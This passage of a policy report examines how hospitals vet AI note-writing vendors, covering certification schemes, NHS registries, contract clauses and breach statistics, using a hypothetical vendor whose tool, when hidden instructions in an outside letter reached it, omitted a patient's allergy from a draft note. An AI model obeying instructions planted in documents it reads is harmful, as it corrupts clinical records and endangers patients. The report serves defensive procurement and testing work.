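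A strict minimum might also exclude every vendor in a new market. The hospital could then give conditional approval. For example, it could allow Tarnwell's tool to be used on conversations, but not on outside letters until a test is complete. This reduces the risk without treating the certificate as proof that the tool resists attack.

### Guidance from the Joint Commission

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals, patient groups and AI companies. The guidance recommends that hospitals encrypt patient data, restrict access, scan for vulnerabilities and carry out regular security assessments. It also recommends that they reserve the right to audit vendors' compliance with data agreements. It does not mention prompt injection or adversarial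 testing.

When buying a product, the hospital should ask how the vendor tested and validated it for its intended use. A vendor could answer with an accuracy study on ordinary visits. The two organisations also suggest checking tools that inform clinical decisions more often than tools that help with documentation. That is sensible for ordinary errors, but hospitals might then rarely check a note-writing tool, even though it reads outside letters and a physician may prescribe from its draft. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's scoring method is more likely to identify this risk.

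CHAI followed up in May 2026 with detailed playbooks, including one on managing outside vendors. CHAI says more than 100 healthcare organisations contributed and that the playbooks provide a framework for a voluntary Joint Commission certification (Coalition for Health AI, 2026). The Joint Commission launched that certification for hospitals and health systems the following week, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

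According to Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026), the new certificate programme assesses a hospital's governance and responsible-use practices and does not evaluate or certify individual AI products. A hospital could earn the certificate and still buy a tool that nobody has tested against attack, as long as it followed a sound process for approving the purchase. Having certified hospitals as customers is therefore not evidence of a vendor's own security.

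### NHS requirements for note-writing tools

NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* lists 30 suppliers of ambient voice technology, which listens to visits and drafts notes. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England makes only "preliminary completion checks" against the requirements. It does not endorse any of the suppliers and leaves all assurance and buying decisions to local NHS organisations.

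NHS England's procurement notice, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, sets three main conditions for suppliers: class 1 medical device status, a current assessment under the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) and evidence of benefit in the NHS. The DTAC is a standard form that covers areas such as clinical safety, data protection and technical security. A supplier could probably meet all three conditions without showing how often hidden text changes a note.

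The registry saves work because a hospital can start from documents that a supplier has already filed. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* describes it as a repository of supporting evidence as well as a list. The law firm adds that NHS England last updated its guidance on these tools in July 2026. A hurried buyer may wrongly assume that the NHS has tested any tool on the national registry.

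NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* tells buyers to accept the standard form without rewriting it, because amended versions slow down purchases, but allows them to send supplementary requests for anything the form doesn't cover. An English hospital could use such a request to ask for an adversarial test report. NHS England also says that note-writing tools may have to meet further standards outside the DTAC.

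Yvette Khozam, chief pharmacy information officer at two NHS trusts, thinks the current checks miss an important risk. In *We can fix the hidden flaws in ambient voice technology*, Khozam writes that the NHS is expanding its use of ambient voice tools under data security standards set in 2016, before AI tools read patient records and drafted text for them. Khozam welcomes a newer national framework that has begun to include AI risks, but asks what happens "when the record itself becomes part of the prompt". The letter that manipulated Tarnwell's tool is an example of this risk, and a supplier could handle patient data perfectly and still be vulnerable to it.

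NHS England seems to regard the registry as a first step. Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry* quotes NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, calling it a "tactical response" to the technology's use in the NHS, and reports plans for criteria specific to AI and large language models. Separately, NHS England and the health department began contacting suppliers in January 2026 to discuss their security controls, and may ask them for evidence, according to Digital Health's *NHS suppliers required to prove cyber security compliance* (2026). Asking for evidence is a stronger check than confirming that a form is complete, but its value will depend on whether anyone asks about the AI model.

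### What hospitals do in practice

There is much more guidance on what hospitals should do than evidence of what they do. CHCANYS, New York's association of community health centres, has published slides from CHAI stating that 72% of health systems use or are piloting AI and fewer than 30% have a formal governance framework for it. The first figure is plausible given the 81% figure for hospitals in the national survey that Richwine and colleagues analysed. But the slides give no source for either number, and CHAI promotes governance guidance, so the second figure needs independent support.

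HIT Consultant (2026) reported that hospital committees had designed their own "uncalibrated" review processes because they lacked a common standard. If that is right, the same vendor could pass at one hospital and fail at another for reasons unrelated to its security. But the article announced CHAI's playbooks, so it is weak evidence of how widespread the problem is.

Everson and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that some early adopters were not the most careful hospitals, but they studied checks of how well predictive models worked, not tests of whether they resisted attack.

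None of these sources shows how many hospitals request an attack success rate or have rejected a vendor because of one. A useful survey would ask hospitals about the last AI contract they signed, including which documents they read beforehand and whether anyone tested the product's resistance to attack. A hospital that filed a SOC 2 report without reading it could answer yes to a broader question such as "do you assess AI security?" The survey's sponsor also matters, because companies that sell review software benefit from a finding that hospitals are unprepared.

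### Small hospitals and vendors that refuse

A small hospital may have one person handling security, the printers and the phone system. If that person spends ten minutes on each of the Health Sector Coordinating Council's 94 questions, one vendor takes almost 16 hours and ten vendors take about four working weeks, not counting the time needed to test the products. The Council has also published a governance framework, and its *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* recommends using it alongside the questions.

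The Council tells small and rural hospitals to concentrate on essential baseline questions, but it does not mark which of the 94 are essential. For a product like Tarnwell's, five would cover most of the danger from attacks on the model:

- Which model does the product use, and who can change it?
- Who attacked the current version, how many times did they try and how often did they succeed?
- Which records can the product open, and what can it do without a person's approval?
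- What happens if a filter or the model stops working?
- Will the vendor tell the hospital before a model change and after a successful attack on any customer?

A small hospital probably also has little bargaining power. The Council describes vendors that insist on one-sided contract terms or refuse to sign a hospital's BAA. A vendor that refuses that ordinary request is unlikely to give the hospital a list of its weaknesses.

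Tarnwell may refuse to share a test report because it worries about leaks or because its agreement with the model supplier forbids disclosure, so a refusal doesn't prove that the report is bad. A hospital can offer to read the report on a shared screen, or ask the testing firm for a summary that leaves out the wording of the attacks. If Tarnwell refuses those offers too, the hospital should treat the product as untested. It can then run its own small test on invented patients, limit what the tool may read, or choose another vendor.

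Hospitals could reduce their workload and gain bargaining power by sharing reviews. Suppose Tarnwell's 60 hospital customers would each spend 40 hours reviewing it, for a total of 2,400 hours. One thorough 200-hour review, plus 8 hours at each hospital to check local settings, would take 680 hours. Tarnwell would also find it harder to refuse a request from 60 customers than from one. Chandra Beasley of the South Carolina Primary Health Care Association, quoted by the Coalition for Health AI, says community health centres already use shared-services models.

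A shared review that includes an attack test is far better than 60 hospitals separately filing the same certificate, but a mistake in it would affect all 60. A hospital that relied on the shared review without checking its own settings would also repeat the error of the Equifax subsidiaries. The group needs money and a named person to repeat the review when the model changes.

The Council's own sample contract could limit both security testing and the sharing of results. Its confidentiality clause covers security assessments and performance benchmarks, and lets the hospital disclose them only to employees and contractors who need to know, which excludes other hospitals. The sample licence also forbids the hospital from reverse engineering the product or trying to extract the model, and a vendor might argue that an attack test does this. Hospitals that use these clauses should add an exception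 for security testing and another for sharing results with other customers in confidence.

### Contract terms

The Health Sector Coordinating Council provides sample wording for 17 contract clauses. Six subjects matter most for attacks on a model.

| Subject | What the sample wording provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Results "including adversarial robustness", updated with each model version | Who attacks, how hard they try and what result is acceptable |
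| Revalidation | After model changes and newly found AI weaknesses, and at least once a year | Whether it includes security testing, which the hospital must specify |
| Audit rights | Inspection on 30 days' notice, with faults corrected within 30 days | Whether the hospital may attack the tool or inspect the model supplier |
| Update notice | Release notes 30 days ahead, with a right to delay or reject | What happens if the model supplier gives less notice |
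| Incident notice | Within 2 hours for critical incidents and 24 hours for others | Whether hidden text that changes a note counts as an incident |
| Liability | A cap on damages, with exceptions such as data breaches | Patient harm from a wrong note |

The clause on test results could help hospitals a great deal, because it would require Tarnwell to provide results it could otherwise withhold. But Tarnwell could satisfy the current wording with a page from its own engineers reporting that 40 of 200 attacks succeeded. The hospital should attach a list of the harms to test, name the testing firms it will accept and state the limit for each harm. It should also specify what happens if Tarnwell misses a limit, such as a delayed launch, a suspended feature or a right to end the contract without a fee.

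An audit right is useful only if somebody uses it and the contract sets obligations that an audit can check. The sample lets the hospital inspect Tarnwell's compliance with the agreement. If the agreement doesn't cover prompt injection, the inspector has no commitment on that risk to check. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI suggest adding penalties for vendors that break a data agreement, which would give Tarnwell a stronger reason to comply. Small hospitals could jointly appoint one inspector.

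Tarnwell can't guarantee 30 days' notice of model updates because its supplier controls the model and may change it overnight. The hospital can ask Tarnwell to use a fixed version where the supplier offers one, and to require notice of changes in its contract with the supplier. If a change happens without warning, Tarnwell should have to tell customers within a day and rerun its saved attacks before using the new model with their patients.

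A right to delay updates can also leave a hospital exposed. If an update fixes a newly discovered injection vulnerability, a hospital that delays it for 30 days remains vulnerable during that time. Elsewhere in the guide, the Council suggests 72 hours' notice for urgent security patches, which suits these fixes better. It also warns that updates sometimes reset a customer's security settings to the vendor's defaults. Hospitals should compare their settings before and after each update, even if Tarnwell says that nothing important has changed.

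The incident clause covers security incidents and model failures, which arguably include a dropped allergy, but Tarnwell might treat the omission as an ordinary error. The sample BAA separately requires notice within two days, but it covers an adversarial attack only if the attack caused a disclosure of PHI or otherwise affected the system's integrity or the confidentiality of PHI. The parties could easily disagree about whether one altered note affects "integrity". Requiring Tarnwell to report any successful prompt injection, whether or not data leaked, would settle the matter. The duty should also cover attacks on other customers, because the same letter may reach another hospital the next day.

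The sample wording protects the hospital least on liability. In its explanation, the Council warns against inappropriately capping damages for patient harm caused by AI, but the sample lifts the cap only for data and confidentiality breaches, intellectual property claims, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and violations of privacy law. If Tarnwell's tool leaves out the penicillin allergy and the patient has a severe reaction to amoxicillin, the cap could still apply, because no data has leaked and Tarnwell may not have been grossly negligent. The hospital should therefore ask for an exception for patient harm or a much higher cap.

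The sample also requires the vendor to cover third-party claims arising from the AI's outputs, but only if the hospital used the product properly. Tarnwell would point out that a physician signed the note. If the logs show that the physician had the note open for four seconds, the hospital may have trouble arguing that it used the product properly. The contract should define proper use in a way that a working clinic can meet. Requiring clinicians to verify every sentence against the original records would defeat the purpose of buying the tool.

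Tarnwell also has to be able to pay. A promise of $10 million is worth little from a start-up with $2 million in the bank. The Council's questions cover what insurance a vendor carries for AI-related liability. The hospital should also read the policy's exclusions, because a policy that excludes AI errors or deliberate attacks would not fund the promise in those cases.

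## Whether security requirements reduce incidents

Certificates, tests and contract terms cost hospitals and vendors money, so it matters whether they reduce incidents. HITRUST makes the strongest claim that certification does. It says that 99.62% of the environments it had certified reported no breach in 2025, and that none of that year's 50 largest healthcare breaches happened in a certified environment. An "environment" is whatever the assessment covered, which for Tarnwell would be its note-writing tool and the systems that run it.

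### How HITRUST counts breaches

HITRUST learns of breaches in three ways. Its contracts require certified companies to report them, assessors ask about them a year after an r2 assessment, and HITRUST's own staff watch public sources. About a third of active certificates are e1s and i1s, which expire after a year and so don't get the assessor's check.

A company can report only the breaches it has noticed. HITRUST quotes an IBM finding that healthcare breaches took 279 days to identify, so a breach may go unreported for months. A certified company also has a motive to decide that a breach happened just outside the certified environment. The breach-rate section does not define a breach, so a note changed by hidden text might not count.

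The share of HITRUST-certified environments without a reported breach was 99.36% in 2022 and 2023, 99.41% in 2024 and 99.62% in 2025. HITRUST's chief executive writes that this progression is "not accidental", but it could be due to chance. The section doesn't give the number of environments, and the fall in the reported breach rate from 0.59% in 2024 to 0.38% in 2025 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only with about 8,400 or more environments in each year.

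HITRUST also states that only 0.56% of certified environments reported a breach "over the prior four years", but that figure equals the average of the four yearly rates. At 0.56% a year, an environment certified for all four years would have about a 2.2% chance of reporting at least one breach, which is still low.

### The comparison with other companies

HITRUST compares its breach rate with four surveys:

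| Survey, as HITRUST describes it | Result | Period | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Cyber Security Breaches Survey, 2025 | 43% of businesses | Past 12 months | A breach or an attack |
| KPMG, 2024 | 40% of companies with revenue over $1 billion | "Recent" | An attack that led to a breach |
| Talker Research, 2025 | 43% of companies | No limit stated | A data breach |
| Munich Re, 2024 | 47% of companies | No limit stated | A cybersecurity breach |

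Only the UK survey clearly covers one year, and it includes attacks that failed. The Talker and Munich Re surveys counted breaches from any time, so one from ten years ago could be included. All four describe whole companies, while HITRUST counts breaches of the certified part.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much these differences could matter. Suppose the 43% in the Talker survey built up over ten years, and each company has ten equally exposed systems:

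- Per company per year: 1 − 0.57^(1/10) ≈ 5.5%
- Per system per year: 1 − 0.57^(1/100) ≈ 0.56%

The second result equals HITRUST's four-year average, so on these assumptions certification would have made no difference. Both tens are invented, and other guesses would make certification look better or worse. Which guess is right cannot be determined from the published figures.

The claim about the 50 largest breaches is also hard to judge without knowing how common certification is. If 2% of the systems that could have suffered such a breach were certified, there is a 36% chance (0.98^50) that none of the 50 breaches would involve a certified system, even if certification had no effect. If 10% were certified, the chance is only 0.5%, and the claim would be impressive. HITRUST describes checking the top 50 breaches, and the federal breach portal listed 710 healthcare breaches that year.

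Certified companies chose to apply, could afford the assessment and passed it, so they probably had fewer breaches than average even before being assessed. The mix of industries also differs from that in the surveys, since software companies hold 36% of active certificates and healthcare companies hold under a quarter.

If certified vendors suffer fewer breaches for any reason, a hospital choosing between a certified vendor and an uncertified one lowers its risk by picking the certified one. The reason matters once the hospital requires a certificate, because some vendors will then get one only to keep the contract, and they may not share the security habits of vendors who got certified voluntarily.

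At one point in its report, HITRUST claims only that the contrast "suggests" its kind of assurance makes breaches less likely. But the press release for the report, HITRUST (2026), appears on a page that advertises "The Only Certification Proven to Work". The figures don't support "proven". HITRUST could produce much better evidence from data it already holds, for instance by comparing the breach rates of companies that scored well with those of companies that barely passed.

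### Whether basic controls prevent incidents

Companies with more security often report more incidents, but many of them bought the security after an attack or because they were attractive targets. This makes it hard to tell whether security reduces incidents. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues got around this problem by using a mandatory official survey of Israeli firms.

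Their study covers 993 firms that knew about cybersecurity directives the government had issued in June 2017. The survey asked about incidents roughly two to three years later. It also asked about 20 controls, including six basic ones: strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware protection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption. The method, called an instrumental variable, works roughly like this:

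1. Of the 993 firms, 384 said they had fully implemented the directives. Gandal and colleagues treat this as a sign that a firm was vigilant before the incidents in the survey.
2. After adjusting for size, industry and use of online services, these firms were about 15 percentage points more likely to have all six basic controls.
3. They were also less likely to have had an incident. The raw figures are 42% against 49%, and the adjusted gap implied by the estimates is about 6 points.
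4. If the controls explain the whole gap, their effect is the gap in incidents divided by the gap in controls: 0.058 ÷ 0.154 ≈ 38 points.

For the riskiest firms, which are large and sell online, that would cut the yearly chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

The estimate is imprecise, with a p-value of 0.09 and a 95% interval from a reduction of about 81 points to an increase of about 5. The fourth step is also a strong assumption. A vigilant firm may train its staff better or react faster, and the calculation counts any resulting benefit as an effect of the six controls. Firms with all six used 18 of the 20 controls on average, against 13 at other firms, so some of the benefit may come from the other controls. But some firms probably implemented the directives because of an incident, and Gandal and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate too small.

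"Incident" in this survey includes attempts that a firm had to deal with, and only about a tenth of the affected firms reported harm. The survey also left out the health sector, and the study did not test certificates. Still, the study gives hospitals a decent reason to insist on basic controls. It is better evidence than HITRUST's comparison because it was designed to separate the effect of the controls from the effect of the kind of firm that adopts them.

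An ISO 27001 certificate may not guarantee even basic security controls. Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme, certifies five technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, access control, malware protection and patching. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's technology department (DSIT), surveyed 53 organisations that held ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the five controls. The sample is small, but a buyer who wants a particular control should name it in the contract.

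### Whether better auditing helps

Audits might reduce breaches even if they weren't designed to. *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2023; not the Liu who tested filters) examines audits of US listed companies' accounts. Financial auditors check who can get into the computer systems behind the accounts, and those systems often share passwords, staff and data centres with the company's other systems.

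Every company in the study already had an auditor, so Liu looked for moments when the auditing improved. The first was an audit firm's initial inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises these auditors. The board did these initial inspections in different years for different firms. Clients of an inspected firm were then 0.4 percentage points less likely to have a data breach in a given year than clients of firms not yet inspected, which Liu calculates as a fall of about 20%.

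The other improvement came from the auditor's experience. After one client suffered a breach, the auditor's clients in other states became 0.7 percentage points less likely to have one, a drop of about 40%. The drop took at least two years to appear. Liu compared only clients in other states because nearby companies could have learned of the breach without the auditor's help.

The inspection result is less certain, because it was significant only at the 10% level and the decline began the year before the inspection. Liu suggests that companies may have tightened their controls in anticipation. Only a quarter of the breaches involved hacking or malware. The reduction was slightly larger for the rest, which were failures such as lost laptops and misdirected files.

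The study gives hospitals a reason to care who did the audit. If better auditing prevents breaches among companies that all have audits, hospitals that accept any SOC 2 report, including one from a firm that copies its conclusions, lose some of the benefit. The result on experience may also apply to AI, though nobody in Liu's study was testing a model. A testing firm that has broken one note-writing tool can try the same letter on the next vendor's.

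### Security that someone else requires

Studies of US hospitals address the effect of making security compulsory more directly. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compared security that organisations bought before any breach with security they bought afterwards. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)* reports a sample of 2,386 healthcare organisations, with data from 2005 to 2009.

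Early investment in security controls was associated with fewer breaches. In a version of the analysis that values the controls in dollars, each unit of early investment was associated with a breach rate about 4% lower (a hazard ratio of 0.960). Where the law pressed organisations to invest, the rate was less than 1% lower (0.960 × 1.032 ≈ 0.991). Later investment made almost no difference either way.

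Johnson's remarks to Vanderbilt University (2013) suggest why. Johnson describes proactive work as finding weaknesses and spending money on the most likely points of failure. An organisation trying to satisfy a rule may instead buy whatever the rule lists.

The same table also contains evidence that requirements help. The law was associated with a 79% lower breach rate (a hazard ratio of 0.212), at least among organisations with no security investment. This very large effect shouldn't be taken at face value, because organisations under such laws may have differed in other respects. The evidence that pressure weakens the effect of investment is also borderline, at about 1.9 standard errors from zero. The safest reading is that compulsory spending may improve security less per dollar than voluntary spending, not that it has no effect.

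*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) studied a programme that looks more like certification. The US government had hospitals declare that they met a set of "meaningful use" standards, to encourage them to adopt electronic health records and protect the data in them. The study matched hospitals that made the declaration with similar ones that had not, then compared how their breaches changed.

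Hospitals that made the declaration had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose in the short term and fell later. Malicious breaches by insiders showed no link with the declaration. The early rise in accidents is plausible because new systems confuse people, and a study lasting only a year could have reached the wrong conclusion about them. The pattern for outside attacks suggests that a security requirement brings a single improvement, and that buyers have to raise the requirement to get another.

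Hospitals with mature security operations may gain the least from compliance. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), which used data from 243 hospitals, found that compliance had no effect on actual security at those with mature operations.

In the largest hospital study, *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) followed more than 5,000 US hospitals, which had 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. They expected hospitals with more security technology to have fewer breaches, but found that these hospitals had slightly more. To check whether breaches had caused the spending, they shifted the data forwards and backwards by a year or more, and the result barely changed.

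Their explanation is that some hospitals adopt technology "symbolically", to look respectable, while others build it into daily work. Among hospitals that adopted it symbolically, more security was associated with a growing likelihood of breaches over time. In the other group, the likelihood levelled off after about a year. Smaller, older and for-profit hospitals were more likely to be symbolic adopters.

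This fits the worry about vendors that want a badge, but the evidence is partly circular. Nobody visited the hospitals to check whether they used their security tools properly. The statistical model sorted hospitals by the path their breaches took, and Angst and colleagues then inferred symbolic adoption from the worse path. Another trait shared by small for-profit hospitals, such as a thin budget, might explain that path equally well. *Where is IT in Information Security?*, a study of 260 US-listed firms over eight years, reached the compatible conclusion that spending on security measures may not prevent breaches unless security awareness also rises.

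All of this favours requirements that a vendor can't meet by buying something. For example, requiring a vendor to show that its filter covers every document the tool reads is a better contract term than requiring it to own a filter, because the vendor has to use the filter to comply.

### When the buyer sets the rule

The UK has the most experience with security certificates that buyers demand. In the DSIT survey of 606 current and former holders of the Cyber Essentials certificate, 35% said they first got it mainly because government contracts required it. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certifying body verifies the assessment. For the Plus version, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems.

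The best-known evidence for Cyber Essentials comes from insurance claims. The DSIT evaluation cites 2022 data in which organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims than those with the same policy but no certificate. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes a later figure of 92% to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, Clark, then the cybersecurity minister, said of the scheme's benefits that "we can now prove that it does".

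The 80% figure comes from a fairer comparison than HITRUST's, because both groups hold the same policy and an insurer has a reason to count claims accurately. It still doesn't prove that the certificate caused the difference. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations were certified, so the certified ones are an unusual group. They also told DSIT's researchers that they would very likely have put the five controls in place anyway. If so, the certificate added little, although according to the evaluation people may be overconfident about this.

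The free policy comes with the certificate, so the uncertified organisations in the 92% comparison must have got their insurance another way, and may differ from certified ones for that reason too. Claims can also undercount incidents, because a company can absorb a small loss without telling its insurer.

The example closest to a hospital's position is St. James's Place, a wealth management firm that began requiring Cyber Essentials Plus across its network of partner firms in 2023. Government Technology's *Ten years of Cyber Essentials* quotes the firm's head of cybersecurity, Matthew Smith, who reports that security incidents fell by around 80% and attributes this directly to the required controls.

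A before-and-after figure from one company can't establish that requiring certification reduced incidents. Smith doesn't say how many incidents there were to begin with, and if 2023 was an unusually bad year, the number would probably have fallen anyway. The company may also have introduced other measures at the same time. It could improve the evidence with little effort by comparing partners that certified early with those that certified late, much as Liu compared auditors. But an 80% fall is large, and the partners didn't choose certification for themselves, which removes part of the self-selection that weakens the insurance figures.

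Other buyers are much less sure. Only 8% of the certified organisations in the DSIT survey had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage suppliers, and 57% said it was too difficult to tell. That uncertainty is reasonable, because a buyer with 20 suppliers and one incident every few years has too few incidents to tell whether the scheme made a difference.

Together, these studies make it likely that basic controls and competent auditing prevent some ordinary breaches. They provide weaker evidence on whether a buyer's demand for a *certificate* has the same effect. Independent researchers also have trouble getting the data they would need. Malliouris and Simpson (2019), in *The stock market impact of information security investments*, explain that certifying bodies are generally reluctant to share records of who holds a certificate, for competitive reasons. They built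 their own list and found that share prices rose after companies gained Cyber Essentials and fell after ISO 27001, but investors' reactions don't show whether the companies were breached.

### The missing evidence on AI

None of these studies measured attacks on an AI model. Angst and colleagues' hospital data end in 2013, and the Israeli survey covered incidents in 2019 and 2020, before hospitals bought tools built on large language models. HITRUST has certified AI security since late 2024, but its 2026 report gives no separate breach rate for certified AI systems. The report also omits how many faults the required tests found, how many the vendors fixed, and how the systems performed when attacked again.

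So the studies don't show whether a vendor that has to test its model goes on to fix it, or whether the fix holds. They also can't show whether a programme of AI vendor reviews has prevented any harm to patients. A hospital would most want to know these things before paying for testing.

Finding a weakness does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. Doctronic twice closed Mindgard's report of flaws while the flaws remained, according to Mindgard. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 against prompt injection before release, and it scored worse than the previous model. No buyer had required either test.

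HITRUST's records on ordinary controls offer a rough idea of what useful evidence would look like. Returning HITRUST customers had fewer corrective plans for weak controls in 2025 than customers overall:

| Assessment | Average plans, all customers | Average plans, returning customers |
|---|---|---|
| r2 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| i1 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| e1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

This is consistent with companies repairing what assessors find, but it may also mean that companies with many problems gave up and didn't return. HITRUST could remove that doubt by following the same companies from one assessment to the next. It could also publish similar figures for AI, showing how many tests found a serious weakness and how many retests confirmed the repair.

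Until someone publishes figures like these, the evidence on ordinary controls is a reasonable guide to only part of an AI product. It should carry over fairly well to limits that ordinary code enforces, such as an account that can't open other patients' records. It is a much weaker guide to filters and model training, which only make attacks less likely to succeed.

### Why counting incidents takes so long

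The obvious way to fill the gap is to require testing from some vendors and not others, then count incidents. The trouble is that serious incidents at any one vendor are rare. Suppose 1% of vendors have one each year and required testing would halve that to 0.5%. The usual formula for the number of vendors in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two incident rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when testing has no effect, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With rates of 0.01 and 0.005, n comes to about 4,700 per group, so the study needs 9,400 vendors for a year. On average, one group would have about 47 incidents and the other about 23.

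| Yearly rate without the requirement | Yearly rate with it | Vendors needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

The third row shows a 20% reduction, about the size of the effect Liu found for inspected auditors. No hospital group buys from 70,000 AI vendors. Following fewer vendors for longer would help in principle, since 470 vendors in each group over ten years give about the same number of vendor-years. But the products would be unrecognisable by the end, and vendors in the untested group would probably have started testing for their own reasons.

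Counting affected hospitals instead of vendors doesn't provide more independent evidence about vendor security. If one company that sells AI note-writing software is breached, 60 hospitals may report an incident on the same day, but all 60 reports describe the same breach.

Missed incidents increase the number of vendors a study needs. If investigators notice only half of the incidents, the observed rates fall from 1% and 0.5% to 0.5% and 0.25%, and the study needs about 9,400 vendors in each group. Uneven detection is a worse problem because it can hide the effect of a requirement. Vendors that have to test may also keep better logs. If they notice every incident and other vendors notice half, both groups report a rate of 0.5% when the true rates are 0.5% and 1%. The requirement then appears to have no effect, even though it halved the number of incidents.

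Public breach records are too incomplete to show whether security requirements reduce incidents. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) collected 1,969 breaches from US government filings for the first half of the year, 509 of them in healthcare. The filings did not give a cause for about one in three breaches, up from 22.6% in 2022. Thirty-six states require companies to report breaches to an agency, but only 21 publish what they receive.

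Totals of people affected are even less reliable. One breach, at the education software company Instructure, accounts for about 80% of the 343 million people in the half-year total, but the figure for that breach is the attackers' claim. The filings that give a count for it add up to about 18,400 people.

An attack on a model might not be identifiable in these records, or might not appear in them. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse sorts causes into hacking, accidental disclosure, insiders, physical loss and unknown, so a prompt injection that leaked patient data would probably be listed under hacking or unknown. If instructions in a letter cause a model to remove an allergy from a note, no data is exposed, and breach notification laws don't require a report.

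### Measures that would show an effect sooner

A quicker study would measure something more common than a breach, most directly the attack success rate at a retest. Tarnwell's first test found a harmful error in 9% of letters. By the same formula, detecting a drop to 1% takes fewer than 120 letters in each round, so testers can have the answer within weeks.

The retest must include new attacks, because the vendor may have blocked only the old ones. The testers also need to put in the same effort both times, because less effort in the second round would make even an unchanged product look more secure.

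Repair time is also useful if it is measured until a tester confirms the repair, rather than until the vendor closes the ticket. The figures must include unrepaired faults. If a vendor fixes six of ten faults in 20 days each and never fixes the other four, averaging only the repaired faults gives a misleading repair time of 20 days. It is more accurate to report that the vendor repaired six of ten faults within 90 days. A vendor could still improve that figure by fixing easy faults first, so the testers should grade severity before the vendor starts work. For weaknesses that a vendor can only reduce, the study should record how far the attack success rate fell.

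A hospital can also measure how often its whole process catches an attack. Staff could plant hostile letters in the records of invented patients and count how many change the draft, how many of those changes trigger a warning, and how many a physician corrects before signing. This comes closer to measuring patient harm than a test of the tool alone. But the result will probably be too optimistic, because physicians who know about the planted letters will read more carefully.

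These measures connect to harm through a simple product:

harmful notes per year = hostile letters × attack success rate × share of errors that nobody catches

If a hospital group receives 12 hostile letters a year, 9% of them succeed, and staff miss half of the resulting errors, it can expect about 0.54 harmful notes a year, or one every two years. Cutting the success rate to 1% reduces that to 0.06 a year, or about one every 17 years. The figure of 12 is a guess, and if the true number is zero, the improvement prevents nothing. If attackers respond by writing better letters, the 1% no longer applies. These measures also would not detect a thief using an administrator's password, so a hospital still has to count ordinary breaches.

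A large group of hospitals could use such measures in a randomized trial, drawing lots to decide which AI contracts get the testing requirement at this year's renewal and which get it a year later. At the end of the first year, the same outside testers would attack every product with the same effort. If 60% of products with the requirement and 40% of those without it stayed below the agreed limit for harmful results, about 95 vendors in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

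That is still more AI vendors than most hospital groups have, so several groups would need to take part. The hospitals would also have to leave the second group's products untested for a year. Hospitals that have no testing requirement now would be no worse off. If the final round uncovers a serious weakness, the testers should tell the vendor and its customers at once, whichever group the vendor was in.
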